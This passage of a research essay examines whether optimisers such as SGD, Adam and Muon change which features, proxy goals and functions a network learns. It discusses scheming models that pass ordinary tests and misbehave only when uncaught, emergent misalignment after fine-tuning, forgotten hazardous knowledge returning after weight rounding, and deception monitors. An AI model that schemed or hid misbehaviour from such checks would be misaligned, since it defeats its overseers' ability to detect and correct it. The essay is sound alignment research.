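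The weak component does not always finish first. Dragutinović and colleagues analysed a simplified attention layer that learns to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. Gradient descent trains one attention head at a time. If the inputs vary four times as much in one direction as in another, it takes about 16 times as long to start learning the weaker direction as the stronger one. Spectral descent trains all the heads together and takes only about 1.6 times as long to learn the weaker direction. The stronger direction finishes first because it needs smaller weights, so the finishing order under spectral descent depends on how far the weights have to move. In a simulation with 20 heads and two directions to learn, gradient descent used no more heads than it needed, while spectral descent used all 20.

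Adam is harder to analyse because it rescales each weight separately, which can mix the components. Dragutinović and colleagues point out that the sign form of Adam follows exactly the same path as spectral descent if each component has its own weights. No such result holds when components share weights. In the earlier 2×2 matrix example, the sign form left the weaker direction unchanged for a whole step.

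### Tasks on which SGD does better than Muon

To see whether the theory describes nonlinear networks, Dragutinović and colleagues trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits. They added one bright pixel to every training image, at a position that depended on the digit, so a network could read the label from either the digit's shape or the pixel's position. They trained networks with SGD and with the full version of Muon, tuning the learning rate of each. They tested the networks on images without the pixel and on images with the pixel in the position for a different digit.

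The network trained with SGD relied on the shape alone for longer than the one trained with Muon, whose accuracy on images without the pixel fell behind its ordinary accuracy earlier in training. By the end of training, when shape and pixel disagreed, the SGD network more often followed the shape and the Muon network the pixel. Simple classifiers trained on the last hidden layer could recover both features from either network, so both networks had learned the two features but relied on them to different degrees.

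SGD favoured the shape of a digit over a single pixel, even though the pixel is much easier to describe. This is probably because the shape covers many pixels and is therefore the stronger signal in the data. SGD thus need not learn the features with the shortest descriptions first, and a short description is what Hubinger means by simplicity in his case for low path dependence.

The next task tests whether a network learns that different situations share one rule. The network has seven input domains and seven output domains, which stand in for formats such as text and images. Each domain has its own linear layer, and all of them share a hidden layer. The network must always map the numbers 1 to 4 to the same four output vectors, but each input domain encodes the numbers differently. Training covers only 14 of the 49 pairs of input and output domains.

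The networks trained with SGD and spectral descent both fitted the training pairs perfectly. The SGD network also answered the 35 unseen pairs correctly, while the spectral descent network mostly failed on them. The SGD network's hidden layer had a rank of about four, matching the task, and the spectral descent network's hidden layer had a much higher rank. Earlier work by Saxe and colleagues explains SGD's success. A shared pathway receives gradients from every pair that uses it, so it grows faster than a pathway that serves a single pair. Spectral descent removes this advantage by making the pathways grow at the same speed. Dragutinović and colleagues did not run full Muon on this task.

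They did use full Muon for their transformer experiment. The transformer had two layers with two attention heads each. Each sequence moved around a circle of eight numbers in steps of fixed size. The model trained on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and was tested on continuing sequences with a step of −2, such as 3, 1, 7, 5, 3. When trained with SGD, it predicted the new sequences nearly as well as those with a step of 2, but it did poorly when trained with Muon. Models trained with Adam and AdamW also failed to generalise. SGD had concentrated the solution in one head, while Muon had spread it across both.

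SGD no longer succeeded on this task when Dragutinović and colleagues switched from squared error to cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. It also failed when they added layer normalisation, when they added the feed-forward layers that ordinary transformers have, and when they reduced the rank of the heads. Muon also failed on the new step size after each of the first three changes. The experiment shows that SGD can find shared structure that Muon misses, but it gives little reason to expect this in a full language model.

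A further test weakly supports the explanation that Muon and Adam fail because they train everything at once. AdamW did better on the new step size when Dragutinović and colleagues switched on the weights gradually, one head at a time and row by row within each head. The support is weak because the result varied a lot with the learning rate. Introducing the step sizes in stages did not help Muon, and neither did weight decay.

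### Datasets on which Adam and Muon do better than SGD

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the value of SGD's bias. In one version of their two-input problem, the positive class has two clusters of points, centred at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3), and the negative class has one, centred at (−0.375, 0). Gradient descent's classifier again uses only the first input, x₁, and here it uses only the sign of x₁. Under sign descent, the neurons that raise the positive class's score turn towards (1, 1) or (1, −1), while the others turn towards (−1, 0). With many neurons, the classifier then uses the sign of 3x₁ + |x₂|, where x₂ is the second input. It therefore labels the point (−0.05, 0.3), which lies closest to a positive cluster, as positive, whereas gradient descent's classifier labels it negative.

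The theorem shows a clear difference in the solutions, but in experiments with finite data and Adam's momentum switched on, Adam was only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points more accurate. Training in batches of 50 also made Adam's decision boundary straighter than full-batch training did.

The differences were larger on datasets with a spurious feature, one that usually predicts the label in training but has no reliable connection to it. Most of these datasets contain a minority of examples in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and spurious feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy for every dataset except the digits with a patch, for which it gives accuracy after swapping the patch colours.

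| Dataset | Intended feature | Spurious feature | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a patch | Digit | Colour of the patch | 66.6% | 86.0% |
| Dominoes | Car or truck | Digit above the vehicle | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 54.4% | 67.2% |
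| CivilComments | Toxicity of a comment | Mentions of demographic groups | 43.7% | 69.6% |

The gaps on Waterbirds and CelebA are smaller than the variation between runs. The gaps on the two text datasets are large, but they may not come entirely from a preference for simple features. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues tried two learning rates for Adam on these datasets and only one for SGD. On CivilComments, SGD's average accuracy was 11 points lower than Adam's, which suggests that SGD trained the model less well overall.

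Dominoes gives clearer evidence because both networks did badly at first. When Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues retrained only the last layer on balanced data, worst-group accuracy rose to 71.0% for SGD and 84.7% for Adam. Both networks had therefore learned something about vehicles that they hardly used, and Adam's had learned more. Adam also did better on a synthetic task with logical rules. At similar training loss, its accuracy on new examples was 97.9%, compared with 89.6% for SGD.

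Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues found similar benefits for Muon. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched the digit in 99% of training images. Muon learned to classify the mismatched images sooner than Signum or normalised SGD with momentum. On Dominoes, Muon did better than SGD throughout training, but Adam eventually roughly matched Muon's accuracy. On MultiNLI, Adam did slightly better than Muon. Learning all components at the same speed may therefore help a network use the intended feature, but it is not the only way to get this benefit.

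### Why the relative strength of the features matters

The linear example with strengths 4 and 1 shows how both sets of results can be right. Suppose one component is the intended feature and the other is spurious, and each optimiser stops training when it has finished learning its first component. Gradient descent stops at about time 2 and spectral descent at time 1. The table gives the intended feature's share of the combined learned strength when each optimiser stops.

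| Stronger feature in the data | Gradient descent | Spectral descent |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 99.9% | 50% |
| Spurious | 0.1% | 50% |

Gradient descent relies almost entirely on the stronger feature, which helps if that feature is the intended one and hurts if it is spurious. Spectral descent weights the stronger and weaker features about equally in both cases.

If training continues, both methods end with strengths of 4 and 1, so the order of learning doesn't affect the final result. In a classifier, however, the order can have a lasting effect, because once one feature predicts the labels well, the loss is low and little gradient remains to strengthen the other.

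Dragutinović and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the brightness of the pixel in their digit images. When the pixel was dim, SGD did better than Muon on images without it. As the pixel became brighter, SGD's advantage shrank, and eventually Muon did better. They found a similar reversal when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel and the test images had misleading pixels.

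This sweep is the best evidence for why the papers disagree, because it changes only the strength of one feature. It also fits the finding by Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues that colour was the dominant component in their coloured digits. They cite earlier work that found spurious features were also dominant in some other datasets. So neither optimiser is better at ignoring spurious features in general, and a prediction has to start from which feature is stronger in the data.

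### Evidence from language models

Frequent words are a stronger component of text than rare words, so the same difference in learning order should appear in language models. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues trained small transformers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Muon improved faster than SGD and Adam on rare tokens, as the theory predicts. It also improved faster on frequent tokens, so part of its lead on rare ones may reflect faster training overall.

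*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares Muon and Adam on larger models, with 124 million and 354 million parameters. It leaves out SGD, which trains such models poorly. The models trained with Muon predicted corrupted text better than those trained with Adam and did better after fine-tuning on new tasks. Their internal activations also had a higher effective rank, which is consistent with Muon learning more components. But these tests compare finished models, so they do not show the order in which the models learned features.

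These tests measured different abilities from the tasks with shared structure on which Muon failed, which may explain the apparent conflict between the results. Dragutinović and colleagues also cite an experiment by Liu and others in which GPT-2 memorised more when trained and fine-tuned with Muon than with Adam or SGD. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), which studied models with 30 million to 600 million parameters, finds that the fine-tuning gap between Muon and AdamW depends on how much data the model saw in pre-training. A result from one training length may therefore not hold for a much longer run.

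A direct test would train language models with SGD, Adam and Muon, record when each model learns particular patterns, and compare the models at equal loss. This is difficult because SGD performs poorly on language models, but Srećković and colleagues brought its performance close to Adam's by using small batches.

### Whether a simple proxy goal comes first

Applying these results to goals means extrapolating from small models, most of them trained on images or artificial tasks. None of the experiments measured a goal, and goals may not behave like input features. If they do, the claim that a model learns a simple proxy goal before the intended one needs separate evidence for each optimiser.

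- **SGD:** The claim is plausible if the proxy is the stronger signal in the training data. A short description is not enough, as the experiment with digits and pixels shows.
- **Muon:** Even a strong proxy may get little or no head start. The proxy and the intended goal could develop together, and whichever needs smaller changes to the weights could finish first.
- **Adam:** The prediction is similar to Muon's if the two goals depend on separate weights. If they share weights, the theory gives no clear answer.

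The difference could matter a lot for Xu's premise that correcting a goal brings diminishing returns. Suppose the proxy is a component of strength 1 and the correction has strength 0.01. In the two-layer linear network, gradient descent takes on the order of a hundred times as long to learn the correction as the proxy, while spectral descent learns the correction in a tenth of the time it takes to learn the proxy. In a real run, Muon also amplifies gradient noise, so a correction weaker than the noise might not be learned faster.

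Even if a model trained with Muon no longer learns the proxy before the intended goal, it may not end up with the intended goal. Muon could also strengthen weak proxies that SGD would have left undeveloped. The model might then have several goals and act on different ones in new situations, much as the digit network had learned both features but often relied on the pixel.

If Muon learns a separate rule for each situation, as the results on tasks with shared structure suggest it may, a model trained with it could acquire separate habits for different kinds of work instead of one general goal. That would make it harder to train a model to pursue the intended goal in every situation. It might also make scheming less likely, since a schemer needs a long-term goal that guides its behaviour across many situations.

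## Checking arguments from the share of parameter space that simple functions fill

According to another family of arguments, the choice of optimiser hardly matters. On this view, far more parameter settings implement simple functions than complicated ones, so almost any method that fits the training data will find a simple function. If this is right, conclusions about models trained with SGD also apply to models trained with AdamW and Muon.

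### From parameters to functions

A network's architecture assigns a function to every setting of its parameters. Researchers call this the parameter–function map. Many settings give the same function, and some functions come from far more settings than others.

Take a unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It answers yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and no otherwise. There are 16 ways to assign yes or no to the four possible inputs. If we draw w₁, w₂ and b evenly from the range −1 to 1, the probabilities are:

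| Function | Probability |
|---|---|
| Always yes | 13/48 |
| Always no | 13/48 |
| Yes only if both inputs are 1 | 1/48 |
| No only if both inputs are 1 | 1/48 |
| Each of ten other functions | 2/48 |
| Yes if exactly one input is 1, and the reverse | 0 |

The two constant functions fill more than half of parameter space. If the training data require the unit to answer no to (0, 0) and yes to (1, 1), four functions remain. One is "yes only if both inputs are 1", with a share of 1/48, and the other three have 2/48 each. Dividing each share by the total of 7/48 gives the Bayesian posterior probabilities, which are 1/7 for the first function and 2/7 for each of the others. Drawing random parameters until a setting fits the data would produce the functions with these probabilities, but an optimiser may produce them with different ones.

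### How closely training matches Bayesian sampling

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the functions that training finds with the ones that random weights produce. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell even digits from odd ones. They stopped each run after the first pass through the data that left no training errors. They recorded the network's labels for 100 new images and treated each possible list of 100 labels as one function, which gives about 1.3 × 10³⁰ functions that fit the training data.

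Mingard and colleagues ran SGD a million times from random starting weights to measure how often training finds each function. They estimated the Bayesian probabilities with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that random networks approach as their layers get wider.

The two distributions matched closely. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian sample. Under either method, a few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability, and the two methods' probabilities for each of these functions usually differed by less than a factor of ten. SGD mislabelled 1.88% of the new images on average, compared with 1.61% for the Bayesian sample.

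Adam and three other adaptive optimisers (Adagrad, RMSprop and Adadelta) also gave probabilities that correlated well with the Bayesian ones. There were smaller differences among them. Adam's distribution was very similar to Adagrad's, and RMSprop's to Adadelta's, but the two pairs differed noticeably. Batch size mattered too, as these results for Adam with cross-entropy loss show:

| Batch size | Learning rate | Average error on new images |
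|---|---|---|
| 32 | Standard | 1.13% |
| 128 | Standard | 2.20% |
| 512 | Standard | 2.67% |
| 512 | Four times standard | 2.14% |

With squared error the trend reversed, and larger batches gave lower error. The share of parameter space that a function fills cannot explain either trend, because it does not depend on the batch size.

Mingard and colleagues ask separately why networks generalise at all and why some generalise better than others. They think volume explains the first, while the optimiser and its settings affect how well a network generalises. Arguments about scheming are closer to the second question, since an aligned model and a schemer would both do well on ordinary new inputs.

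The match also weakened when good functions had less of an advantage in volume. After Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, the trained networks' average error was 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the Bayesian sample. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Bayesian probability, but only 24.3% of the probability under training.

Mingard and colleagues suggest that optimisers tend to find functions that fill a large volume of parameter space because these functions also tend to have large basins of attraction, the sets of starting points from which training reaches them. They compare this to evolution, which tends to find the RNA shapes that many genetic sequences produce before it finds rarer ones. The explanation assumes only a local search from a random start, so it could also apply to Muon, but Muon did not exist when they ran their experiments.

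### Finding solutions by random search

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tests the idea without gradients, using a random search called Guess & Check. The method draws every weight at random between −1 and 1 and keeps the network if it classifies every training example correctly. Chiang and colleagues applied it to a small image network with over 10,000 parameters, using 2 to 32 training images from two classes. The networks it found were about as accurate as those trained with SGD, although the same architecture can fit the training images while misclassifying all 10,000 test images. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that networks generalise because good solutions fill more of parameter space than bad ones.

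Chiang and colleagues compared networks that had the same loss after their weights were rescaled. They acknowledge that SGD does much better when the losses aren't matched, because most of the random networks have a relatively high loss.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that Chiang and colleagues had also started SGD from weights that were too large, between −1 and 1. Such weights make the loss tiny as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly, so SGD nearly stops. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD reached 83.6% accuracy from this start, and random search reached 82.8%. From a standard, smaller start, SGD reached 96.3%. Widening the network improved SGD's accuracy but did little for random search, while adding layers lowered the accuracy of both. SGD therefore has a bias in this setting that volume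 doesn't explain.

Sixteen images is very little data, but random search cannot handle many more, because the chance of fitting every image by luck falls quickly with each one added. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reached 600 images from ten classes by estimating the volumes indirectly. Its networks use only weights of +1 or −1. A random walk flips a few weights at a time, and a running correction makes it less likely to enter combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the correction for each combination gives an estimate of how many weight settings produce it.

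The table gives accuracy on new images for their basic network, which has about 76,000 weights. "Random" is the most common accuracy among all the weight settings that fit the training images.

| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, trained | Clothing, random | Clothing, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

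The trained networks' lead shrank from 30 points to 13.5 on digits and from 27 points to 9 on clothing. One exception was a deeper network, whose lead on digits grew from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. In the basic network, random solutions for the digits still made more than twice as many errors as trained ones at 600 images.

Pakman and colleagues describe their training method as gradient descent, but they used Adam, adapted to binary weights, so their results are direct evidence that Adam does not simply sample by volume when data are scarce. They also describe an experiment by Yang and others with larger training sets. For many of the models in that experiment, the typical solution was at least as good as the one that highly tuned SGD found, although in one case this effect disappeared in wide networks. Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) call the volume hypothesis an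 open question for wide and deep networks in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*

Random search is hopeless for language models. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied Pythia 31M, a transformer with 31 million parameters. They estimated a chance of about 1 in 10^360,000,000 that random starting weights would land in the region around the trained weights where the model makes nearly the same predictions. Their method measures how far the weights can move in random directions before the predictions change too much, then computes the region's volume from those distances. It tends to underestimate the volume, and therefore the chance.

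The estimated volume shrank during Pythia's training. In an image network with 3.4 million parameters, it was smaller for a version that Scherlis and Belrose deliberately trained to do badly on new images. Both results fit the volume hypothesis. But the experiments do not compare the volumes of different solutions with how often an optimiser reaches them, so they do not show that Adam samples a transformer's solutions by volume.

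### What the learning coefficient measures

The learning coefficient describes how fast the volume around a single solution shrinks as the tolerance decreases. In the earlier example, it was ½ for the loss w² and ¼ for w⁴. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the interval for w⁴ is ten times as wide as the interval for w² (0.2 against 0.02), and at 10⁻⁸ it is a hundred times as wide.

With many weights, the volume ratios multiply. Suppose the loss around one solution is a sum of squares in 100 directions, and the loss around another is a sum of fourth powers in 100 directions. Their learning coefficients are 50 and 25, respectively. At a loss tolerance of 0.0001, the low-loss region around the second solution has more than 10¹⁰⁰ times the volume of the region around the first.

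A lower coefficient guarantees more volume only when the tolerance is small enough. The loss 10¹²·w⁴ also has a coefficient of ¼, but at a tolerance of 0.0001 its interval is only 0.0002 wide, a hundredth of the width for w². Its interval is wider than the one for w² only at tolerances below 10⁻¹². This is one reason to estimate the volume itself, as Scherlis and Belrose do. In Pythia, the volume changed with the tolerance roughly as if the loss were curved like w² in every direction. Singular learning theorists usually measure lower coefficients than that implies. Scherlis and Belrose suspect the difference arises because they measure changes in predictions instead of loss, or because they weight parameter settings by the starting distribution.

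*Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes the abundance of simple functions to the architecture. Its experiments reproduced the results of Chiang and colleagues with squared error instead of cross-entropy, but not with an architecture designed to lack the bias towards simple functions. The volume of parameter space that a function fills does not depend on the optimiser. The optimiser matters only for the further claim that training reaches solutions in proportion to their volume.

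### Whether Adam samples by volume

The model whose perfect solutions lie on the line 2a + b = 5 shows how this further claim can hold for SGD and fail for Adam. Suppose the starting values of a and b are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. A Bayesian who starts with this distribution and learns that 2a + b = 5 gets a normal distribution along the line, centred on (2, 1), with the same standard deviation. Gradient descent with small steps produces the same distribution, because it moves every starting point to the nearest point on the line.

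Adam moves every starting point along (1, 1) instead, so its endpoints are centred on (5/3, 5/3). This centre is about 0.75 away from (2, 1), or more than seven standard deviations. In this model, SGD is a perfect Bayesian sampler and Adam is a very poor one, although both minimize the same loss from the same starting distribution.

All the solutions in this example belong to one connected set, and Scherlis and Belrose do not expect even SGD to follow the posterior within such a set. They propose a weaker hypothesis, which they intend to cover Adam too, that training reaches each separate low-loss region with probability proportional to its volume. The line example does not contradict this hypothesis. But the hypothesis does not predict which solution training reaches within a region, so an argument that relies on it must show that aligned and scheming models lie in different regions.

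Gradient noise could in principle make an optimiser sample from the Bayesian posterior, but the conditions are demanding. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would do this if its noise were equally strong in all directions, did not change with the parameters, and had the right overall strength.

The earlier formulas for a single weight show how SGD and Adam depart from Bayesian sampling. In a valley with curvature h, the posterior variance of a weight is proportional to 1/h. The variance from training is proportional to σ²/h under SGD and to σ/h under noise-dominated Adam, where σ is the weight's noise level. If the noise levels of two weights differ by a factor of 100, the ratio of their variances differs from the posterior ratio by a factor of 10,000 under SGD and 100 under Adam. Adam is closer to Bayesian sampling here, but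 only for fluctuations around a solution that training has already reached.

The singular learning theory claims described earlier, by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues and by Hennick and De Baerdemacker, are about SGD. Scherlis and Belrose, whose measure is closely related to the learning coefficient, also discuss adaptive optimisers. They compare Adam to natural gradient descent, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the network's predictions. Such a method partly undoes the advantage that the architecture gives simple functions, because having many parameter settings helps a function less. Scherlis and Belrose think this may explain why adaptive methods often generalise worse than SGD.

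Their explanation is speculative. Adam resembles natural gradient descent only loosely, because it rescales each weight's gradient separately, while natural gradient descent multiplies the whole gradient by the inverse of a matrix that covers all pairs of weights. Adaptive methods also do not always generalise worse than SGD. Adam did better on several of the datasets with spurious features. In the digit experiments of Mingard and colleagues, Adagrad's average error was 1.53%, slightly below SGD's, although the Adagrad runs continued for longer after fitting the data.

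### The ball-volume objection

A commenter in an online discussion raised another doubt about Adam. SGD and Adam both favour solutions near their starting point, but they measure distance differently. The points within Euclidean distance r of the start form a ball. The points where no weight has moved by more than r form a cube, which contains the ball and is far larger when there are many weights:

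| Number of weights | Volume of the cube divided by volume of the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 400 |
| 100 | 5 × 10⁶⁹ |

The commenter concluded that a network trained with Adam can reach so many more parameter settings that Adam's bias toward small movements is hardly a bias toward simplicity.

The volumes are correct, but they depend on comparing the cube and the ball at the same radius. A cube whose corners lie at distance r from the centre fits inside the ball, and in ten dimensions it has 0.4% of the ball's volume. The right comparison depends on how far each optimiser moves the weights in practice.

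The volume an optimiser could reach also does not determine where it ends. In the line example, full-batch Adam goes from (0, 0) to (5/3, 5/3) however large a cube we draw around the start. The size of the cube would matter only if Adam's endpoints were spread throughout it and the additional points mostly implemented complicated functions.

Random search gives some evidence on the second condition, because Guess & Check draws its weights from a cube. Peleg and Hein also drew weights from normal distributions, which, like a ball, are the same in every direction within a layer. Networks found either way had similar accuracy, so drawing from a cube did not produce worse solutions, at least in that small network.

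The objection does work against a narrower argument, that a trained model must be simple because its weights have moved only a short Euclidean distance. Under Adam, small changes to many weights can add up to a long Euclidean distance, so someone who makes this argument about SGD would need a different argument for Adam.

### From simple functions to goals

An argument from volume is most credible for AdamW when the volumes differ enormously. If an optimiser changes the odds by a factor of ten, that hardly matters when one function fills 10⁵⁰ times as much of parameter space as another, but it could make the other function more likely when the ratio is only five. The volumes are the same for Muon, but none of these experiments measured how Muon samples them.

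None of them estimated the volumes of aligned and scheming models either. Mingard and colleagues define a function by its labels on 100 ordinary test images, so two networks that agree on those images count as the same function even if they would behave differently in a rare situation. Under a similar definition, a schemer that passes every ordinary test would count as the same function as an aligned model.

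Their measure of complexity is the share of inputs that have a close neighbour with a different label. A function is simple by this measure if its output rarely changes between similar inputs. A preference for such functions resembles the low-frequency bias that *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* cites against scheming. Their results therefore do not show that training favours goals with short descriptions.

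Comparing one aligned model with one scheming model can also mislead, because the total volume of each kind matters. Suppose one aligned solution fills a million times as much of parameter space as any single scheming solution, but there are ten million scheming solutions. Together, the scheming solutions could then fill ten times as much space as the aligned one. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) makes a similar point about minima in general, which can fill a large volume together even if each is small. Anyone arguing from volume therefore still has to count the possible scheming solutions.

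Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates will eventually help to detect scheming and other hidden behaviour. The network they trained to do badly on new images had a smaller estimated volume than the normal one, even when they measured it only on training images, where the two networks behaved alike. This is encouraging, but that network failed on new images in general, and the volume of a schemer that misbehaves only in rare situations might be much closer to that of a normal network.

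Even a strong preference for simple functions would not guarantee safe ones. Pakman and colleagues point out that whether a model generalises well depends on which function the developers wanted, as well as on the training data. Suppose the two-input unit decides whether an AI system may act, and the inputs record whether the user and a supervisor have approved. The developers want it to answer yes only if both have, but they train it only on cases where both approve or neither does. Based on volume, the intended rule has a probability of 1/7, and rules that let the system act with only one approval have the other 6/7. Adding the two missing cases to the training data would leave only the intended rule. For a model that might be a schemer, the missing cases are those in which it could misbehave without being caught, and developers may find these hard to include in training.

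## Testing directly whether the optimiser changes behaviour that matters for alignment

A more direct approach is to train the same model with different optimisers and compare how the resulting models behave. Few experiments have done this for alignment-related behaviour, and readers disagree about what the most relevant one found.

### Emergent misalignment and training loss

Fine-tuning a language model on narrow bad data, such as code with security holes, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment is a good test of implicit bias because a model that gave bad answers only in the narrow domain would fit the fine-tuning data just as well as one that became harmful in general.

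In an online discussion, one commenter summarised a 2026 paper as finding less emergent misalignment with Muon than with SGD. Another replied that the paper's first figure shows the opposite. Neither mentioned the models, the learning rates or the number of runs, so the exchange is not evidence for either claim. Interpreting the paper's result also requires knowing whether the models had reached the same training loss. SGD often lowers the loss more slowly than Muon, and a model that has learned less from bad data may be less misaligned for that reason alone.

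Models trained with different optimisers may differ in misalignment only because they reached different training losses. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several Qwen models and Phi-4 with LoRA on narrow datasets, including one of risky financial advice. In most cases, broad misalignment rose as the training loss fell, roughly in proportion to the drop in the logarithm of the loss. For example, if each halving of the loss added 5 points of misalignment, a model trained with Muon to a loss of 0.5 would be 5 points more misaligned than one trained with SGD to a loss of 1.0, even if the optimiser had no other effect.

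Zhang and colleagues also looked for exceptions to this pattern. They fine-tuned one model on the financial advice with a range of learning-rate schedules, some cosine and some cyclical, and searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest gap between such pairs shrank as they scored more answers, so the apparent exceptions were probably mostly sampling error. Changing the schedule therefore did not produce a clearly better-aligned model at equal loss. These experiments varied only the schedule, so changing the optimiser still might.

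The learning rate and batch size can affect safety even when the fine-tuning data look harmless. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that training on selected benign examples made models more harmful as the learning rate rose above 5 × 10⁻⁵, until the effect levelled off. With 100 examples, harmfulness tended to peak at batch sizes between 10 and 20. If researchers change the optimiser and these settings together, they can't tell which change caused a difference.

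### Whether unlearning lasts

The clearest evidence that an optimiser can change a safety-related property comes from research on unlearning. Unlearning trains a model to forget particular material, such as copyrighted text or hazardous knowledge, while keeping its other abilities. The forgotten material often comes back after small changes to the weights.

Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, used each of several optimisers to make a model with 7 billion parameters forget the text of the Harry Potter books. They then rounded the weights to 4 bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run. Before rounding, Adam, 1-bit Adam (which steps along the sign of Adam's update) and Sophia (which also uses estimates of curvature) were about equally effective at making the model forget the text. After rounding, the Adam and Sophia models recalled much more of the books than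 the 1-bit Adam model did.

The advantage of sign-based steps was less consistent when Lang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the forgotten text for 100 steps. The forgetting lasted much better in models trained with a method that estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at randomly shifted weights. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, more of the forgetting also lasted with this method after fine-tuning on 40 forgotten examples. But these models had forgotten less to begin with, and in the book experiments they had also lost more of the knowledge they were supposed to keep.

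Lang and colleagues then moved the weights in a straight line from Adam's solution to each of the others. Recall stayed stable all the way to the sign-based solutions, but not on the way to the solution found without gradients. This suggests that the sign-based solutions lie in the same low-loss region as Adam's. Two optimisers can therefore reach the same region and still produce models that respond differently to rounding.

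The explanation is uncertain. Lang and colleagues suggest that less precise optimisers find solutions that tolerate disturbances. They also cite earlier work in which a higher learning rate made unlearning more robust to rounding, so sign-based steps may have helped only because they moved the weights further. Their main comparisons do not include Muon.

### Adam's privileged basis

Adam also changes how a transformer represents information internally. Each layer reads from a shared vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output to that vector. Layers read and write through weight matrices, so the network still computes the same function if the stream's coordinates are rotated and the matrices are adjusted to match (apart from a small effect of some normalisation layers). In theory, then, no coordinate should stand out from the others.

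Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. They found that some coordinates stand out from the rest. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates reached values above 6 or below −6 on a batch of test text. A network has a privileged basis when its individual coordinates matter in this way.

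Kurtosis measures how much a few extreme values dominate. For entries with a mean of zero, it is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average second power. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If 999 coordinates are +1 or −1 in about equal numbers and one is 20, the kurtosis is about 161/1.96 = 82. Rotating the coordinates at random spreads the large value across all of them and brings the kurtosis back to about 3.

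Elhage and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the outliers. The outliers remained when they removed the normalisation layer's dependence on coordinates. Rotating a trained model barely changed its loss, so rounding errors in the forward computation did not explain the outliers. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, but their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. The most likely remaining cause was Adam, which normalises each coordinate separately.

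Caples and Neuhaus tested this by training a transformer with 12 million parameters on TinyStories. The excess kurtosis (the kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with SGD plus momentum. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, but they trained it until it did, so a difference in loss cannot explain the result.

Other experiments support the same explanation. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces a version of Adam that computes its running averages in rotated coordinates, which effectively eliminated the outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) finds fewer outliers with a lower learning rate or a larger ε, the constant in Adam's denominator. It also finds fewer outliers with SGD than with Adam in an image classifier that both optimisers trained at similar speeds.

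Muon's effect is less clear. Its matrix updates do not depend on the choice of coordinates, but developers usually train the embeddings with AdamW, and the embeddings write directly to the residual stream. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares models fine-tuned with Adam and Muon on eight benchmarks. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four, slightly lower with Adam on two, and about equal on the other two. Fine-tuning may be too short to remove outliers that formed in pre-training, so a model trained with Muon from the start would be a better test.

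A privileged basis matters for reading a model's internals, but we can't infer the model's goals from it. A rotated copy of a model gives the same answers as the original, so if the original schemes, the copy does too. Singh found something similar in matrix reconstruction. Rotating the coordinates changed the matrix that Adam found by about a third, but it did not make the reconstructions systematically better or worse across twelve problems.

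Researchers who look for signs of deception in single coordinates may find them in a model trained with Adam but not in an equivalent one trained with SGD. Caples and Neuhaus also mention early evidence that the features found by sparse autoencoders, which break activations into interpretable parts, line up with the outlier coordinates. A monitoring tool developed on models trained with AdamW should therefore be tested again on models trained with Muon. Outliers can also affect behaviour indirectly by increasing rounding errors when developers compress a model.

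### Do optimisers produce different kinds of models?

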